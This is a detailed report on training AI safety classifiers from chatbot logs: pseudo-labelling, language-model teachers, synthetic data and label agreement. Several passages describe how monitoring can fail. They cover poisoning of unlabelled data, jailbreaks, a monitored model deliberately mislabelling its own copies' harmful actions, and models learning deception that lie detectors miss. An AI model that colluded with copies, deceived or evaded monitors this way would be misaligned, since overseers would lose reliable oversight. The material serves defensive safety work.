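People can use disagreement between several versions of a classifier to decide which pseudo-labels to check. Lovitt and colleagues used 500 labelled and 1,500 unlabelled posts from a Reddit forum about suicide to train classifiers that sort posts into four levels of risk. They ran self-training five times, each time setting aside a different part of the labelled posts for validation. Within each run, they accepted the most confident 25% of predictions for each class, so that common classes couldn't crowd out rare ones. The classifiers from the five runs then voted on every unlabelled post.

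The votes were unanimous for 1,056 posts. Two people checked the other 444, found that the majority label was right for 287 (64.6%), and corrected the rest. The table gives the F1 for the rarest class, posts that describe a past suicide attempt (41 of the 500 labelled posts).

| Training data | F1 for past attempts |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels | 46.7 |
| Plus 1,500 pseudo-labels | 58.9 |
| Plus 1,500 pseudo-labels, with disagreements corrected | 72.0 |

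These scores are uncertain. Each validation set contained only about eight posts from the rarest class, and the first score had a standard deviation of 28 points across the five sets. Most of the models that voted had probably trained on the posts later used for validation, so some information may have leaked through the pseudo-labels. On a separate test of 100 posts, the final model had a weighted F1 of 74.6 over all four classes, close to its validation results.

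Nobody checked the labels on which all five models agreed. The models shared much of their training data, so they probably shared some mistakes. A provider should therefore have people check a random sample of the unanimous labels as well. Adding a different kind of model to the vote would help, though that model would make errors of its own.

### Planted data

Anyone who uses a chatbot can add text to its log, so someone could try to corrupt a classifier trained on it. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that controlling 0.1% of the unlabelled data was enough to mislead semi-supervised training, while a comparable attack on supervised training required controlling 1% of the labelled data. Existing defences against poisoned training data were poorly suited to this attack. The experiments used image classifiers, so the percentages may differ for text.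 Alam and colleagues describe targeted poisoning of pseudo-labels as an open problem.

To limit the effect of planted data, a provider can cap how many conversations from one account enter each training round and remove near-duplicates. This would also keep a few heavy users from dominating the data. OpenAI's 2022 pipeline similarly gave large groups less than their proportional share of labels. But there doesn't seem to be a published test of account limits for safety classifiers, and they can't stop someone who controls many accounts or work if the provider has removed user IDs. Having people review new kinds of text before training would offer more protection, because planted data would then have to get past a person as well as a classifier.

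### Held-out labels and rollback

A provider also needs a test set that never receives pseudo-labels. If the classifier labels the test set, a successor that repeats its mistakes gets a perfect score. In the AutoDAN example, the successor would be marked correct whenever it let through one of the 1,460 attacks labelled harmless. For this reason, Lovitt and colleagues validated their models only on posts that people had labelled.

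The test set needs new human-labelled items from time to time, because a set collected in March can't measure how well the classifier handles an attack that first appears in June. The provider should also check recall for each kind of harm separately, since overall accuracy can rise while the classifier catches fewer cases of a rare harm.

If recall falls, the provider can go back to an earlier classifier, but it also has to remove the wrong pseudo-labels from the training set so that the next classifier doesn't learn them again. To be able to remove a whole batch, the provider has to record which classifier assigned each label and when. The *ADAPT* method leaves less to undo because each month it trains on the original human labels and newly selected pseudo-labels, without carrying over earlier ones. Errors can still pass from one month to the next because the previous month's classifier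 assigns the new labels.

No published experiment appears to measure how much damage rollback prevents in self-training. Rollback works only if someone notices the problem while the provider still has the earlier classifier and the data needed to retrain it. Retention limits may have removed some of that data by then.

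## Using language models to label logged conversations

A classifier that trains on its own labels tends to repeat its own mistakes. A provider can instead take labels from a different and usually stronger model (the teacher) and train a small classifier (the student) to reproduce them. The student learns the teacher's mistakes, but a stronger model should make fewer mistakes than the small classifier would.

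### From written policy to small classifier

The provider first writes its policy, with definitions, exceptions and some borderline examples. It puts the policy and one logged exchange into a prompt and asks the teacher whether the exchange breaks the policy, or how probable it is that it does. People check a sample of the answers. If the wording of a passage in the policy has led to wrong answers, the provider rewrites the passage and labels the exchanges again. Finally, it trains the student on the exchanges and their labels.

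A live classifier has to answer before the user notices a delay, but labelling a log has no such deadline. If the teacher needs ten seconds per exchange, labelling a million exchanges would take about 2,800 hours, or a little over a day with 100 copies running in parallel. The student can be far faster. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that processes a short text in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 milliseconds for a classifier with 8 billion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs even less computation, about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

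Checking a random sample of all the teacher's labels would reveal little, because nearly all of the exchanges are harmless. When harm is rare, most of the teacher's "harmful" labels can be wrong even if it labels 99% of the log correctly. People who checked 200 of the exchanges marked harmful would quickly notice this, but finding the harmful exchanges that the teacher missed is much harder.

### Hard and soft labels

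A hard label is 1 or 0, and a soft label is the teacher's probability that the conversation is harmful. The provider can get a soft label by prompting the teacher for a probability, by reading the probability it assigns to the word "harmful", or by prompting it several times and taking the share of "harmful" answers.

As in self-training, each update changes the student's raw score by an amount that depends on the label minus the student's current probability. The table gives a hypothetical example.

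| Exchange | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push with a hard label | Push with a soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a phishing email | 0.98 | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.28 |
| Explains why phishing emails work | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.15 |

The hard label is 1 for both exchanges, so the student learns to score them equally high. With soft labels, it learns to give the explanation a borderline score, which helps the provider choose a threshold later.

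Soft labels add nothing if the teacher gives 0.99 to everything it flags. *FlexGuard* (2026) tries to get more informative scores by giving a strong model a rubric that divides a 0–100 scale into five severity levels. It then rescales the scores to fit the safe or unsafe labels already in its public datasets, which improved agreement with people. A deployment log has no such labels for correcting the scores.

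### Documented cases

| Source | Labeller | Text | What the labels trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 | Synthetic exchanges | Probe on Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *FlexGuard* | Strong language model | Public moderation datasets | Moderation model |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Benchmark items marked unsafe | 0.3-billion-parameter classifier |
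| OpenAI | Safety Reasoner, an internal model | Live traffic | Nothing that OpenAI has described |

None of these cases is a published example of the full procedure applied to a chatbot's log. Hakimi and colleagues came closer by training classifiers on GPT-5.2's labels for real TikTok comments.

Anthropic's synthetic exchanges already had hard labels from the process that generated them. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these with soft labels from the larger classifier, and the probe did about equally well with either. This doesn't support preferring soft labels, but it is encouraging for logs, where only the larger classifier's labels would be available. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. That almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.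 Anthropic also ran a later system on live traffic to measure its flag rate, not to collect labels.

A label for a whole exchange doesn't show where the harm starts, which is a problem for a student classifier that has to score a response while the model is still writing it. Suppose two responses share a harmless opening paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Anthropic's team averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position by an amount that rises exponentially with this average. Positions with low averages then have little influence on training, so the probe can score the opening low in both responses. A confident false alarm in a harmless response still gets a large penalty.

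For GLiGuard, GPT-4.1 labelled only texts that the WildGuard dataset already marked unsafe, so it couldn't catch harmful texts that the original labels had missed. It assigned each text a category of harm and, for prompts, a jailbreak strategy. Zaratiana and colleagues describe the original labels, which GLiGuard also uses, as human, but GPT-4 had produced many of them. Letting the predicted harm category trigger a flag raised the average F1 on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7. On OpenAI's moderation set, however, it added false alarms that lowered F1 from 73.0 to 69.0, and on responses it made no difference on average.

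OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, and it returns its reasoning along with a verdict. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. Safety Reasoner sometimes reviews live content after the user has received the response, and in some launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses Safety Reasoner's verdicts to train the small classifiers that choose which content Safety Reasoner reviews, though that would be an obvious use for them.

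The reasoning can help people find unclear passages in a policy. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that it may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy provided, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the label is correct.

### Agreement with human labels

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports the most detailed figures. GPT-4o sorted 60,000 model responses in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, and bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of them. The table lists agreement (κ) by category and, separately, by language.

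| Category | κ | Language | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 0.71 | Hindi | 0.69 |
| Health misinformation | 0.70 | Bengali | 0.67 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.68 | Marathi | 0.65 |
| Religious hate | 0.67 | Urdu | 0.65 |
| Offensive or hateful speech | 0.66 | Tamil | 0.64 |
| Political manipulation | 0.61 | Gujarati, Kannada, Telugu | 0.63 |
| Gender and caste discrimination | 0.61 | Odia, Malayalam | 0.61 |
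| Misinformation and conspiracy | 0.59 | Punjabi | 0.60 |
| Tricky or ambiguous prompts | 0.56 | Nepali | 0.57 |

The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.67, slightly higher than GPT-4o's agreement with them. With about 250 responses per language, each language's figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so most of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

GPT-4o mostly erred by missing harm. In a review of 400 responses, it had labelled 33 unsafe ones as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. If it labelled 18.7% of these 400 as unsafe, the same share as overall, it caught only about 65% of the unsafe ones.

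Agreement is higher when the labeller only has to choose between safe and unsafe. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a κ of 0.84 for both Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. For mental health, *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports a κ of only 0.33–0.39, although a model agreed with two experts on 78–87% of 100 counselling dialogues. On ToxicChat's real user prompts, OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.81 for Safety Reasoner and about 0.79–0.80 for the two gpt-oss-safeguard models.

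Some published human labels aren't independent of model predictions. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a person sorted 2,123 conversations into nine categories and reached a κ of 0.59 with six open-weight models. The annotator then revised the labels after consulting the models' predictions, so agreement with the final labels would overstate how well those models match unaided human judgment. A provider should hide the teacher's verdicts from the people whose labels are used to check them.

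Agreement varies more by kind of harm than these averages show. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with one another, without human labels, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to κ that handles several annotators. Alpha was 0.42–0.61 across six languages when the models judged whether responses to prompts about violence and similar harms were safe. It was slightly below zero in every language for prompts about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, even though pairs of models gave the same verdict 74–79% of the time.

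The models disagreed partly because no stated policy covered whether a language model should give financial advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other models mostly accepted it. A written rule would probably remove much of that disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash also often failed to flag missing warnings, which a rule might not fix. In one case it marked the Hindi version of a response unsafe for lacking a warning, but marked the English version safe even though it lacked the same warning.

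High raw agreement can also hide disagreement about the harmful items. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek gave the same label to 90% of 400 responses. But the DeepSeek judge marked safe 26 of the 62 responses that Llama Guard marked unsafe, so student classifiers trained on the two sets of labels would learn to separate safe from unsafe responses quite differently.

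### Errors in the human labels

Models and people disagree on labels partly because people disagree with each other. In a sample of only 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), models and human annotators gave a response the same severity score 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for pairs of humans. *BabelSafe* (2026) asked ten people to check each label in a model-generated set covering 13 language settings. Individual answers matched the labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time for responses written to be borderline.

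Zaratiana and colleagues list benchmark labels that are hard to defend. A request for a hit man is labelled safe, while "Are you doing well today?" is labelled unsafe, apparently because the annotator judged the whole conversation it came from. A teacher model that labelled both correctly would lose points on the benchmark.

For ordinary categories of harm, a strong model with a clear policy is probably about as reliable as a single annotator. Its errors may still do more damage in training than an annotator's more random ones, because a model that misreads a kind of text tends to misread it every time. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes earlier audits in which an output's style, a shift in the data or an attack on the judge changed which harmful texts the judge missed. It also notes that safety classifiers may misjudge responses that combine a refusal with harmful help. If the labelling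 model treats any text that opens with an apology as a refusal, a classifier trained on its labels will probably let through every harmful answer that starts with "I'm sorry, but".

### Several teachers with the same mistakes

Having several models vote removes fewer errors than one might expect, because they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, each with 100 human answers. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. For k models, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

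k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

This number can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however many such models vote. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such question on average. When all nine agreed on an answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single model 71.8%.

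These questions weren't about safety, where the correlation may differ. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for models that compare pairs of texts, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between individually accurate models. Choosing the strongest available teachers may therefore make their votes less independent.

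Human annotators' errors overlap less than models' do. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 4.0–5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, which suggests that a second human opinion adds more than a second model's. Adding a different kind of classifier may also help. In Anthropic's tests, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other, and combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

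### Leniency towards a model's own text

The teacher may be too lenient when it labels responses that it or a related model wrote. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models scored the psychological safety of 3,000 chatbot responses. Gemini gave its own responses an average of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave the same responses 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude were each 0.12 points harsher on their own responses. No human labels show which scores were right.

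The choice of teacher can affect the labels even apart from self-preference. In the same study, Claude flagged 15.3% of responses for unsafe advice, GPT-5 flagged 4.1% and Gemini flagged 1.5%. A provider that switched from Gemini to Claude would get about ten times as many positive training examples from the same text.

Other studies find smaller effects. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were modestly lenient toward models from their own family, after accounting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were. *AURA-Eval* (2026) replaced the judge from the tested model's developer, and the share of results rated safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, with no statistically significant changes. But that judge was one of three on a panel, so the other two would have hidden much of any bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026)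 points out that a model can prefer its own answers simply because they are better, so older estimates may be too high.

The layout of the prompt also affects how accurately a model rates work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code or take actions and then rate the result, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the user presented the work. In a test of code correctness, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its own earlier turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one turn. In one security test, models were five times as likely to approve a harmful patch if they had just written it. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the work made little difference, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

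A provider labelling a log offline can easily avoid this bias by pasting each exchange into a new conversation as material to judge. Adding "was that response harmful?" to the end of the original conversation to save money would reintroduce the bias. The provider might also miss it in testing, because the bias was often weak or absent when the test examples came from another model.

### The monitored model as labeller

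A provider may want to use the monitored model or a closely related model as the teacher, because users' conversations then stay within the company and a model that can answer a request written in code or riddles can probably also decode it when labelling. Anthropic similarly used a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 to label training data for a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The fine-tuning gave the teacher information about harm that the original model may have lacked.

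Without such training, the teacher may make the same errors as the monitored model. Suppose 1,000 users disguise a harmful request, and the model fails to recognise 50 of them and answers. If the same model labels the log, it may mark all 50 exchanges as harmless. An unrelated teacher that also misses 5% of disguised requests, but independently of the monitored model, would miss only two or three of the 50. In practice, different models' errors overlap, so the difference would be smaller. Still, the exchanges that the monitored model answered are the most important to check with a different model or a person. A jailbreak that worked on the monitored model may also work on a related teacher when it appears in the text to be labelled.

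The monitored model might also label badly on purpose. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier papers that suggest a model might deliberately fail to report harmful actions by another copy of itself, though they consider this an unlikely cause of the bias they measured. A provider can check for this by adding exchanges that already have trusted human labels to every batch, in the same format as the rest, and comparing the teacher's accuracy on its own responses with its accuracy on other models' responses.

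## Training on text that models generate

An output classifier has to judge text that models generate, so responses in deployment logs shouldn't be excluded from its training set for being machine-written. Synthetic data, which a model writes on request to serve as training examples, can differ from real traffic. A real user who wants help with a poison may be vague, misspell words and spread the request over six messages, while a model asked to write such a request may state the harm in one clear sentence. Synthetic responses can also differ from real ones in length, and a thousand of them may contain less variety than a hundred real ones.

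Providers still need synthetic data for harms where real examples are too rare or too dangerous to collect. A log may contain almost no conversations about making nerve agents, and few providers would want to pay contractors to write them. A model can also write examples for a new rule before any user has broken it.

### How Anthropic builds a synthetic training set

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the process in unusual detail. The version for chemical weapons has five steps:

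1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless topics in plain language. Purifying restricted chemicals is harmful, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.
2. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, writes queries on these topics. It then writes harmful and harmless responses to them.
3. Another prompted model removes any refusals that slipped in.
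4. Anthropic makes altered copies by translating or paraphrasing the text, changing the system prompt, or adding known jailbreaks. It also combines these changes.
5. It adds a pool of harmless queries and responses. These came from outside contractors, not from production traffic.

In a separate test by Anthropic, adding text on harmless topics made the classifiers over 40% more robust to jailbreaks, even though their training data already included the contractors' pool. A classifier that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, and more attacks then get through. Anthropic also greatly expanded the harmless topics after an early prototype, built for a broader set of weapons, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. It made more kinds of altered copies and reset the thresholds as well. The later system, for chemical weapons,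 raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations. Because so much changed between the two systems, the improvement can't all be due to the harmless topics.

The harmless list also included crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, and ordinary topics such as gardening. Leaving out any of these groups made the classifiers worse.

False alarms remained common on advanced chemistry. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. Larger classifiers did better, so Anthropic attributes the problem to the classifiers' limited understanding. The list of topics may also contribute, since much of the harmless chemistry on it concerns household products, food and high-school lessons.

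Deployment logs can help with this even if the provider never trains on them. In early experiments, Anthropic reduced false positives by adding harmless topics that the previous classifier had refused too often. A log of real conversations is a good source of such topics.

Anthropic also had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. These improved the prototype, but Anthropic left them out of the later system because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful topics. Anthropic recommends checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

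### OpenAI's mixed results in 2022

OpenAI's earlier experience shows that the quality of synthetic data matters a great deal. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write posts about self-harm from a template filled with random details, such as the narrator's age, the type of text and a word that had to appear. People labelled the posts, which gave the team enough data to train a first classifier.

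An early classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team therefore wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The classifier could no longer rely on the insult or the group alone. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the public training data raised the AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The templates also reduced the bias somewhat, though the team acknowledged that the synthetic data had limitations.

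The team also generated twice as many examples as it had labelled and took each label from the prompt, so a text counted as harmful if the prompt had asked for harmful text. Adding these examples to the training data made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues point out that many studies reporting a benefit had only a handful of real labels, whereas OpenAI already had a large, good set that the wrong labels could make less accurate. GPT-3 was also much worse at following instructions than current models, so a provider that repeated the experiment today would probably get fewer wrong labels, though it would still have to check a sample of the labels.

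### Shortcuts in synthetic data

A classifier can learn the wrong feature even when every label is correct. If a provider generates all its harmful examples with a model and takes all its harmless ones from a log, the classifier can get a perfect score by recognising the model's prose. Such a classifier would miss attacks that people wrote themselves and flag harmless users who paste in text from a chatbot. Anthropic reduces this risk by having a model write both harmful and harmless examples.

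Single words in generated text can also reveal its label. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to detect conversations that could have serious consequences. When they asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the examples relied too heavily on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write queries about them in various tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, and used it to remove examples in which words like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

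The finished probe still relied on some shortcuts. It rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but the rating changed to low-stakes when the team deleted the word "emergency".

Sentence structure can mislead a probe too. *False Sense of Security* took malicious prompts and replaced the harmful part, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified at least 98.6% of the original prompts correctly but recognised only 8–37% of the new ones as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased two sets of the new prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100%. A simple model that counts short sequences of words also scored 84–100% on data similar to its training data, so a high score on such data doesn't require understanding harm.

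Matched pairs, which differ in only one respect, make it harder for a probe to learn shortcuts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such pairs for sycophancy and deception. In each sycophancy pair, the user makes the same false claim and only the reply differs. In each deception pair, the model states the same fact, but one system prompt describes an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. The probe therefore can't tell the two statements apart by their wording, but it may learn to detect the instruction to deceive, which real conversations usually don't contain.

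### On-policy and off-policy responses

Researchers often train probes on off-policy responses because the monitored model rarely misbehaves on its own. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, had too few real examples of concealment and evasive answers, so it used Gemini 3.8 Flash to write deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 scenario templates. It then ran the dialogues through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on that model's activations. These activations come from the monitored model, but they may differ from the ones it has when producing its own lies.

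*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared on-policy lie detectors, trained on the model's own responses, with off-policy detectors, trained on a fixed dataset called DolusChat. It tested both kinds on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC on paired responses, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Training data | Spontaneous lies, 8B | Spontaneous lies, 70B |
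|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Off-policy | 0.54 | 0.53 |

On lies that the model was instructed to tell, the scores were between 0.90 and 1.00. On-policy training helped with spontaneous lies, especially for the larger model, but the gap between instructed and spontaneous lies was much larger than this improvement. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The study doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. But a provider searching its logs for lies is looking for spontaneous ones, and high scores on instructed lies are weak evidence that the detector will find them.

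Off-policy data seems to work better when the problem is visible in the text. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector of false statements only on GPT-4o-mini's answers to mathematical questions, and the detector also worked well on mathematical answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. Transferring the detector to a new subject was harder, and tests on programming tasks showed that it needed broader training data.

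A probe's performance also depends on which model supplies the activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on five models and tested each probe on text from the other models. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, found that probes trained only on synthetic reasoning generalized to reasoning that the monitored model wrote itself.

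Anthropic's results fit this pattern. The harmful responses in its training data come from a helpful-only model, so they are off-policy for the model that the classifier protects. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues' best probe caught nearly all attacks by human testers. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever wrote them, but a false statement may be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. A provider can therefore probably rely on off-policy text to train a classifier to detect dangerous instructions, but it should be much more careful with harms that depend on the model's reasons for acting.

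### When a classifier's verdicts train the next model

On-policy data also changes whenever the developer trains a new model, and the classifier may contribute to the change. The developer can remove flagged responses from the new model's training data or penalise them during reinforcement learning. The developer then trains the next classifier on the new model's logged responses.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful responses per million and the classifier flags 900 of them. Training on those verdicts removes 95% of the kinds of harm the classifier flags but doesn't affect the kinds it misses.

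| Per million responses | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 900 | 45 |
| Harmful and missed | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 31% |

The new model produces 145 harmful responses instead of 1,000, but the same classifier now misses 100 of them, and the number of correct flags has fallen by 95%. A provider that looked only at the flags would conclude that the problem had almost disappeared. If it then used the classifier's outputs as labels, the 100 missed responses would enter the next training set labelled harmless.

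False positives can persist in a similar way. If the classifier wrongly flags role-play, the next model learns to avoid it, and the log then contains fewer harmless examples that could correct the classifier.

The loop could also increase the harm that the classifier misses. A model may learn a version of a harmful behaviour that the classifier doesn't flag, rather than giving the behaviour up. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight* studies this risk by using a lie detector's verdicts in preference learning, which trains a model on comparisons between responses. The detector used the original model's activations throughout, which could have made the results look too good, so the researchers also trained and tested a new probe on the trained model's activations. They found that using the original activations didn't explain the rates of undetected deception they had reported.

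Retraining a probe accounts for changes in activations but doesn't supply missing labels. A provider can also keep a separate classifier whose verdicts never influence the model's training, and have people label a random sample of each new model's responses. In the example above, a random sample would have to be very large to find the 100 missed responses, so the provider would also need the targeted searches that help find any classifier's blind spots.

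### Model collapse

Researchers have studied a related loop in models that generate text or images. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a loss of performance when successive models train on more and more generated data.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simple case in which each "model" is a normal distribution fitted to samples from the previous one. The variance eventually shrinks to zero. If each fit uses n samples and the standard maximum likelihood estimate, the expected variance after t rounds is

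(1 − 1/n)^t × the original variance

With 100 samples per round, an average of 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Unusual values become rarer first, because each sample contains few or none of them.

Keeping the real data can prevent model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work in which adding new real data in each round also prevented collapse.

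*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), however, notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a proof that collapse can persist even when real and synthetic data are mixed. The disagreement is partly about how to define collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines it as error that grows without limit, and a model can avoid that and still be worse than one trained on real data.

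These results don't apply directly to a safety classifier, because the classifier produces labels, not the text it trains on. When a fixed model writes examples from a list of topics, as in Anthropic's pipeline, that model doesn't train on its own output. A classifier that repeatedly trains on its own labels can lose rare classes, but this is because the labels change, not because the text becomes less varied.

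Model collapse matters more if generated examples are used to produce the next batch. In 2022, OpenAI put existing harmful examples into prompts to generate similar ones. If a provider repeatedly did this with examples from earlier batches, unusual forms of harm could gradually disappear from its training set. Starting each batch from real examples should prevent most of this loss.

### Subliminal learning

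Generated text can also pass on a model's traits without mentioning them, an effect called subliminal learning. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. After training, the student was more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

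*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to a model's weights, and the rank sets the size of that addition. The effect was strongest at certain ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. When the preference was for wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training at one rank, this rose to 50.4% with the same system prompt as in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt. When the system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9%.

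Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there.

A safety classifier is unlikely to pick up traits in this way, because it normally learns only to predict a label, whereas the student learned to reproduce the teacher's numbers. Training a probe doesn't change the monitored model. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier was a partial exception, because it was also trained to predict the next token of the text. It is unclear whether even such a classifier could pick up a trait that would affect its judgements, such as leniency towards fraud rather than a fondness for wolves, from a generator's unrelated text.

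A lenient generator may write only mild examples of fraud, which leaves the classifier no severe ones to learn from. Anyone who reads a sample of the examples can notice this gap, unlike a preference hidden in numbers.

### Adding real traffic

A small amount of real data can make a synthetic training set much more useful. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on six datasets, five of them written by people. When trained only on synthetic data, the probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 but detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested.

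McKenzie and colleagues then added labelled examples from the datasets they were testing on. As few as 32 improved the probe, and with enough of them it beat every language model they had prompted for the same task. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. GPT-4o labelled the training and test data, and the team removed ambiguous cases from both, so the probe would probably do worse on ordinary traffic. The comparison still supports using both synthetic and real data rather than only one.

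Half of those 32 examples were high-stakes. People would have to label many randomly chosen items to find even 16 examples of a rare harm, but a classifier trained on synthetic data could choose the first items for them to label.

Using several generators should also help, because the classifier can't rely on one model's style. The benefit may be limited if the models have similar habits, so it makes sense to choose models from different developers and vary the instructions. A provider can check how closely the synthetic text resembles logged text by training a small model to tell harmless examples of the two apart. If the small model does this easily, the words and patterns it relies on show how the synthetic text needs to change.

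### Testing on real exchanges

A classifier's score on held-out synthetic text can be a poor guide to its performance in use. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful part of their test set consisted of about 4,000 altered versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get harmful responses.

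One of their most compute-efficient methods retrained only the last layer of a large model. On this test, it did about as well as a separate classifier that needed around 25% as much computation as the large model. But classifiers of this kind had a much higher loss on held-out synthetic data than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. A developer who compared the classifiers only on synthetic data might have rejected a good, efficient one.

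There may be no real harmful exchanges to test on for the rarest harms. The best substitute is usually a set of attacks by people trying to break the system, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used in 2026. They included only attackers whose exchanges were not in the training data, so the classifier couldn't benefit from having learned a particular person's tricks. Harmless exchanges are not scarce, so a provider can test on its own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' synthetic training data already worked well, but they name training data closer to production traffic as a possible improvement.

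## Setting thresholds and measuring errors on unlabelled traffic

After training a classifier, a provider has to choose a threshold and then measure how often the classifier is wrong on real traffic. Counting flags requires no labels and gives a good estimate of the false positive rate, but it is much harder to estimate how much harm the classifier misses.

### What the flag rate reveals

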